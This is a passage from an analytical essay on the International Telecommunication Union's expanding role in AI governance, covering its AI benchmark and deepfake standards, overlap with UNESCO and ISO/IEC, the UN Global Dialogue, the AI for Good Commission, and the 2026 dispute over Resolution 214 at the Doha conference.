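Bilel Jamoussi, deputy director of the ITU's standardization bureau, argued at the summit that standards are the most practical starting point for cooperation on AI governance. Treaties need political agreement that hardly exists at present, but engineers from rival countries can still agree on how to measure something. *Let AI Standards Become a "Common Language" of International Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the overseas edition of the Chinese state newspaper People's Daily, makes a similar case. It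 describes international cooperation as moving from discussing the technology to writing rules that everyone can use.

Stokel-Walker replied that "none of this is neutral plumbing", because whoever writes the benchmarks decides what counts as safe, capable and trustworthy.

This objection applies to some standards more than others. The ITU is also developing ways to measure how quickly a model starts to answer and how much text it produces per second. Beijing and Washington can agree on these measurements more easily than on whether a model's answer about the status of Taiwan is "reliable". Even friendly governments run into this problem. When Japan and Britain jointly tested whether models' safeguards held up in languages other than English, differences in how much risk each country would accept affected the exercise.

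F.748.44 leaves most of these choices to the people who write and run the tests, so control of the testing system matters more than the text of the standard. Other governments would have good reason to distrust the scores if CAICT ran the system alone. They would have much less reason if several countries wrote the questions and published them with the results, although developers could then train their models on the questions.

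Governments are also building AI tests outside the ITU. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that Chinese authorities have started work on a national safety benchmark that addresses data leaks and false answers. Ten other governments and blocs, including the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and Kenya, have compared methods in a network since November 2024. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* does not list China among them. The ITU is one of the few places where China and the network's members could work on the same test, which is the best argument for doing that work there. There is little evidence so far that they are doing so.

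### Deepfakes and AMAS

The ITU, ISO and IEC announced the AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards Collaboration (AMAS) at the AI for Good summit in May 2024 to work on standards for detecting deepfakes and showing where images, audio and video come from. Participants include Microsoft, CAICT, the detection company Deep Media, and WITNESS, a human rights group that helps journalists check suspicious footage. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which has its own specification for recording a file's origin and edits, also takes part.

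AMAS published two papers in July 2025. The technical paper maps more than 35 existing standards in five groups: content provenance, trust and authenticity, asset identifiers, rights declarations and watermarking. Most of these are ways to mark or trace a file. None of the groups is specifically for detection, although the ITU's March 2026 report describes both papers as work on "standards for deepfake detection". The paper recommends that standards bodies reconcile overlapping standards and make them work together. This is useful because a label added by one company's software is of little use if another company's software cannot read it.

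The policy paper is for governments. It recommends a "prevent, detect, respond" approach:

- **Prevention** covers labels, watermarks, records of a file's origin and public education.
- **Detection** means finding manipulated content while protecting personal data.
- **Response** includes legal penalties, ways for people to dispute a decision, and bans on platforms that often host infringing content.

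It also suggests that governments consider certification schemes for authentication tools, and that companies use digital signatures and secure timestamps.

Some of this is ordinary standards work, but some of it concerns what people may say. The paper lists satire and parody as types of misleading content and warns that they are difficult to police. It also covers "malinformation", which is true information used out of context to cause harm. A government could use either category against its critics. The paper tells regulators to respect privacy and avoid discrimination, and it defends legitimate uses of synthetic media. Still, human rights law governs when a state may restrict satire or true statements, and a telecommunications agency has no special competence in that law.

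### UNESCO, the human rights office and the ISO/IEC committee

Other parts of the UN do have that competence. UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. It covers subjects including data, education, gender and the environment. Under it, governments should assess the ethical impact of AI systems, and AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. Like an ITU Recommendation, it is not binding.

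In 2023 the UN human rights office reported to the Human Rights Council on technical standards for new digital technologies. It warned that technical choices can affect privacy, free expression and other rights, and that cost, complexity and closed procedures keep many civil society groups out of standards bodies. It urged those bodies to become more open and to consider human rights while they write standards. The ITU's facial recognition draft was an earlier example of closed standards work, as the public learned about it only through a leak.

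In principle, UNESCO sets out ethical aims, the human rights office explains what international law requires, and the ITU writes technical specifications that respect both. But the link between the human rights office and the ITU is weak. The ITU's March 2026 report describes no joint work on standards with the office. The closest example is a statement on children's rights and AI, released in January 2026, which the ITU drafted with UNICEF and the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child. The human rights office provides that committee's staff, but a joint statement does not give human rights lawyers a place in the ITU's study groups.

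The ITU and UNESCO overlap more directly when they advise governments. UNESCO has a method for assessing whether a country is ready to use AI ethically. The ITU has its own AI readiness framework, and a guide to turning the results into national plans is forthcoming. The ITU also teaches a course on AI governance that covers ethics and law and helps officials draft five-year roadmaps. People from 33 countries attended the first course in Geneva in October 2025. The two agencies' tools have different emphases, but a small ministry could easily end up filling in similar questionnaires for both.

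The ITU overlaps with ISO and IEC on technical standards. Their joint committee on AI, SC 42, dates from 2017 and has published a common vocabulary for AI, a quality model for AI systems and ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that auditors can use to certify how an organization manages its AI. SC 42 therefore covers many of the same general topics as the foundation model standards of the ITU's Study Group 21.

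Coordination has improved somewhat. The ITU's record for F.748.77, approved in December 2025, lists liaison with SC 42 and the engineering association IEEE, while its record for F.748.44 does not. That month, the ITU's Study Group 17 also sent SC 42 and others a notice about its security benchmark, *LS/o on new work item of XSTR.AI-GSB* (2025). Other committees learn about a project through such a notice but get no say in whether it goes ahead. JPEG AI, an image compression system that the ITU developed jointly with ISO and IEC, is a better model because the three bodies share a single standard.

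### The inter-agency working group

The UN addresses the overlap among its agencies mainly through the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI (IAWG-AI). The High-Level Committee on Programmes, where UN agencies coordinate their policies, set up the group in 2020 under the joint leadership of the ITU and UNESCO. It had over 40 member bodies in 2024 and over 60 by March 2026.

IAWG-AI contributed to UNESCO's ethics recommendation and wrote ethical principles for the UN's own use of AI. It then worked on a white paper about AI governance from July 2023 to March 2024, with 57 UN bodies taking part. The white paper advised the UN to present its existing instruments as a "combined toolbox" and to build on functions that the surveyed agencies had already tested. The advice was sensible, but the agencies were assessing the value of their own work.

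The toolbox became the UN AI Resource Hub, a public website that the ITU and UNESCO built with the UN Development Programme. It lists over 800 AI projects across the UN. The ITU's separate annual report listed 729 projects in 2025, up from 406 a year earlier, although some of that rise may come from better reporting.

By March 2026 IAWG-AI had become what the ITU calls a "stable institutional coordination mechanism", with the ITU and UNESCO as its joint secretariat. By then the UN General Assembly had asked it to map the UN's AI training and other capacity-building programmes. ITU members had recognized the group in Resolution 101, and UNESCO's executive board had recognized it in a separate decision.

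Joint leadership helps because neither agency can easily claim to speak for the whole UN on AI, and each can see what the other is planning. But none of the group's main outputs assigns a subject to one agency or calls for another to give one up. The Hub can help a ministry find two readiness tools without settling which one it should use. Both lead agencies would also risk losing work under a strict division of labour. On balance, joint leadership makes the overlap easier to see and manage, but also more permanent.

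In 2025 the ITU's secretary-general began a review of the agency's own AI work, which mapped over 100 activities and considered which to expand, keep or end. The March 2026 report to the ITU Council groups the activities under three headings: solutions and knowledge, skills and capacity, and standards and policy. The report names no activity that the ITU decided to end, and it refers the Council to a request for more money.

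## The disputes of 2025 and 2026 over the UN dialogue, a new commission and the AI mandate

On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which set up a scientific panel on AI with 40 experts and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue is a meeting where governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss how to cooperate on AI. World leaders had promised both in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. The ITU's part in the Dialogue drew it further into AI governance, which Resolution 214 did not mention.

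### Running the Global Dialogue

The ITU shares the secretariat role with UNESCO and the UN technology envoy's office, which answers to the UN secretary-general. The Assembly asked the secretary-general to find this support within existing resources, including from the inter-agency working group that the ITU and UNESCO already led. The ITU probably got the role in part because it had staff and meeting rooms in Geneva and the Assembly offered no new money.

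The secretariat supports the Dialogue but does not govern it. The Assembly set the Dialogue's subjects, and two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, summarize the discussion. ANCOM's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a notice from Romania's telecoms regulator, describes the Dialogue as a platform for discussing cooperation and sharing best practices. Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) notes that it cannot regulate or make binding decisions, but suggests that it could set the agenda and help states agree on voluntary norms.

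The ITU is therefore one of three organizers of a meeting with no power over anyone. Organizers still have some influence, because they prepare papers, suggest speakers and sort through participants' submissions. Sharing the work with UNESCO and the envoy's office limits how far the ITU can use that influence for itself.

The Assembly also decided to hold the first Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, back to back with AI for Good, and the second in New York in 2027. Small delegations could attend both Geneva events on one trip. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, the Dialogue drew more than 3,000 participants on 6 and 7 July, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. Recurring themes in the co-chairs' summary, which gives no agency new powers, included unequal access to AI, human rights and the protection of children.

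The shared venue makes it easy for outsiders to mistake the UN's Dialogue for part of the ITU's summit. In its press release *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026), the ITU celebrated a "Geneva Digital Week" that ranged from technology showcases to "historic discussions on AI governance". It counted over 12,000 participants from 177 countries at the summit and a related UN forum on the information society. In this way, the ITU could come to look like the natural home of AI governance without a vote to give it that role, as Gregory Francis warned in 2024.

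The ITU also now describes its role more broadly than its constitution does. In a 2026 report to its Council, it called itself "the UN agency for digital technologies" and said it was ready to "mediate human-digital co-existence". It also credited the 2022 conference with sharpening its focus on AI governance, although the AI resolution members adopted there is about networks. These claims do not change the ITU's legal powers, but governments that want its role to be narrow have reason to object to them.

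### Who gets to speak at AI for Good

Critics had already questioned how much independence the ITU allows at its summit. Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist at Trinity College Dublin, gave a keynote there in July 2025. She had served on the UN advisory body whose 2024 report recommended a scientific panel and a policy dialogue on AI.

Birhane said that hours before her talk, the organizers told her to change her slides or not speak. By her account, they wanted her to remove references to Israel and Palestine, replace "genocide" with "war crimes" and drop a slide accusing Meta of illegally downloading data to train its AI. She made changes, gave the talk and later published the original slides. The ITU did not deny asking for the changes, but responded that speakers were welcome to share their personal views on technology's role in society.

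The two accounts are compatible, since an organizer can welcome a speaker's opinions and still ask for particular slides to be removed. The ITU has 194 member governments, so its reluctance to host an accusation of genocide against one of them is understandable, if not very admirable. It does not owe companies the same diplomatic caution, and authors suing Meta had already made a similar allegation in an American court. If Birhane's account is right, the request to remove the Meta slide is the more worrying part of the episode for anyone who hopes the ITU can discuss AI companies candidly.

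A year later, in the week of the Global Dialogue, the ITU launched the AI for Good Global Commission. It is modelled on the Broadband Commission, which the ITU and UNESCO founded in 2010 to press for wider internet access. The Broadband Commission brings together ministers, company executives and heads of UN agencies. It publishes an annual report and sets non-binding targets, such as getting the price of basic broadband below 2% of average monthly income.

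An open letter praised the ITU but objected to the absence of civil society and academics from the new commission. It also asked the ITU to clarify the commission's role.

The absence matters more if the commission advises governments on rules for AI, because its members would not include the people most likely to disagree with governments and companies. If it only promotes useful AI in schools or farming, it is an advocacy group, and a narrow membership does limited harm.

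The Broadband Commission is also an imperfect model because nearly everyone involved in it wanted more broadband. Phone companies could make money by connecting people who wanted to be connected. AI companies often want wider use of their products too, but many questions in AI governance concern when to restrict that use or make the companies pay for harm. Following the model also did not require the ITU to leave academics out, since the economist Jeffrey Sachs, for example, has been a member of the Broadband Commission.

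Civil society groups could speak at the UN's open meeting that week but had no seat on the ITU's smaller and more prestigious body. CADE counted more than 1,000 stakeholder organizations at the Dialogue. APC's *Pushing for grounded and inclusive action at the WSIS Forum* (2026) describes how one international network of civil society groups took part in the meetings from 6 to 9 July, including a session on measuring gender equality in AI governance.

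### The American proposal on Resolution 214

The US government, by contrast, objects to the UN governing AI at all, regardless of who takes part. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to take centralized control of AI. When the General Assembly voted on the scientific panel the following February, only the United States and Paraguay voted against it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026). The United States is also leaving UNESCO, the ITU's partner in the Dialogue's secretariat, at the end of December 2026.

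It took the same position to the ITU's Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha, where members could revise Resolution 214. The American proposal was one of six on the resolution. Anthony Rutkowski described it on CircleID a week before the conference. By his account, it would:

- replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the resolution
- remove references to concerns that members share
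- prohibit ITU work that supports AI governance, regulation or ethics.

The change of name is strange because "superintelligence" usually means AI that far surpasses people at almost everything, while most of the ITU's AI work is on much more ordinary systems. Read literally, the new wording would shift the resolution away from the work that the ITU is best qualified to do.

The prohibition would have had larger effects. It would have threatened the ITU's AI governance course, its readiness framework, its joint leadership of the inter-agency group and its place in the Dialogue's secretariat. It could also have covered some technical standards, because regulators often use standards to specify what a company must test or label. Its effect on standards would have depended largely on who decided whether a standard "supports" regulation.

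The United States had a reasonable case for some limit. An explicit list of excluded subjects would be clearer than the phrase "within its mandate" in the 2022 resolution. But a total ban would stop the ITU from training officials in small ministries on how other countries regulate AI, as well as from making rules. Such training takes no decision away from any government.

The United States was more isolated on this than before. It had partnered with Canada and Australia in 2022 and 2024, but in 2026 it filed alone, and Australia submitted its own text. The other four proposals came from the African and Arab regional groups, from CEPT, which represents European telecommunications administrations, and jointly from China, India and Viet Nam. Rutkowski called all five "modest". The three regional groups together include roughly 100 countries, although not every member always supports its group's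 proposal.

The timing did not help the American proposal either. The ITU's *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026) lists it as posted on 25 October, 15 days before the conference opened. It also lists American proposals to change Resolution 71, on the ITU's strategic plan, and Resolution 102, on its role in internet policy, so AI was only part of what the United States wanted to revise.

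European governments also wanted limits, but different ones. In June, the Council of the EU (2026) approved positions that oppose a new treaty conference like the one in Dubai and refer to the "distinct roles and responsibilities" of different international bodies. They also call for "zero nominal growth in the contributory unit", the basic amount from which the ITU calculates what each state pays. That would keep the unit at the same number of Swiss francs despite inflation. The ITU had asked for more money for its AI work, so a frozen budget could restrain that work even if members left its mandate unchanged.

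### What happened in Doha

The conference opened on 9 November 2026, and three days later members re-elected Doreen Bogdan-Martin as secretary-general with 164 of 173 votes. She ran unopposed this time (Alexander, 2026, *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*), so the total is weaker evidence of support for the ITU's AI work than it appears.

Washington supported Secretary-General Bogdan-Martin while trying to remove much of the AI work the ITU does under her. The United States also won seats on the ITU Council, which controls spending, and on the Radio Regulations Board, which helps settle disputes over radio frequencies and satellites. Those decisions affect American companies and military systems, so Washington can want a capable ITU led by an American for that work and still want it to stay out of AI policy. However, Bogdan-Martin has to carry out what the members collectively decide, and the American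 proposal would have tested how well a secretary-general backed by Washington could do that.

Alexander, a former US official who managed the end of American oversight of ICANN, welcomed the elections as leaving "democratic nations in control" of the ITU. That slightly overstates the result, since the new deputy secretary-general, Adel Darwish, comes from Bahrain, a monarchy. The other three elected officials are from Japan, France and Estonia. Nele Leosk of Estonia defeated Cosmas Zavazava of Zimbabwe, the head of the development bureau, leaving no African in the top team. All five leaders now come from high-income countries. Developing countries still have most of the votes, and many of them must have voted for these candidates, but the ITU's claim to speak for poorer countries on AI would be easier to believe if someone from one of those countries held a senior post.

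The conference ended on 27 November. The ITU announced in its *Press Releases, Media Advisories and Statements* (2026) that governments had achieved "consensus on AI, digital resilience and lunar communications". Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026) reported the agency's first resolution on lunar exploration. Gibson (2026) wrote in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* that the agreements would determine the ITU's work programmes. CircleID reported that the agreed priorities on AI included standards for security and interoperability, and technical expertise in developing countries.

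The agreed text of Resolution 214 is not public. The ITU posted the provisional Final Acts, which contain the conference's decisions, on the closing day, but only authorized users can open them. The announced priorities do not show whether the American ban survived, because both governments that want the ITU to stay technical and those that want it to do much more could accept standards for security and interoperability. The word "consensus" does not show this either, since the United States may have dropped the ban or the others may have accepted a weaker version.

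The Final Acts have 158 signatories, although 179 delegations attended. The gap is weak evidence of a split like the one in Dubai, since delegations may have left early or lacked the right credentials. States can also sign with reservations, so a signature does not prove that a government was happy with the AI text. The ITU published its 2022 resolutions and will probably publish these too. Until it does, people outside the ITU cannot check whether it still has permission to work on AI governance.
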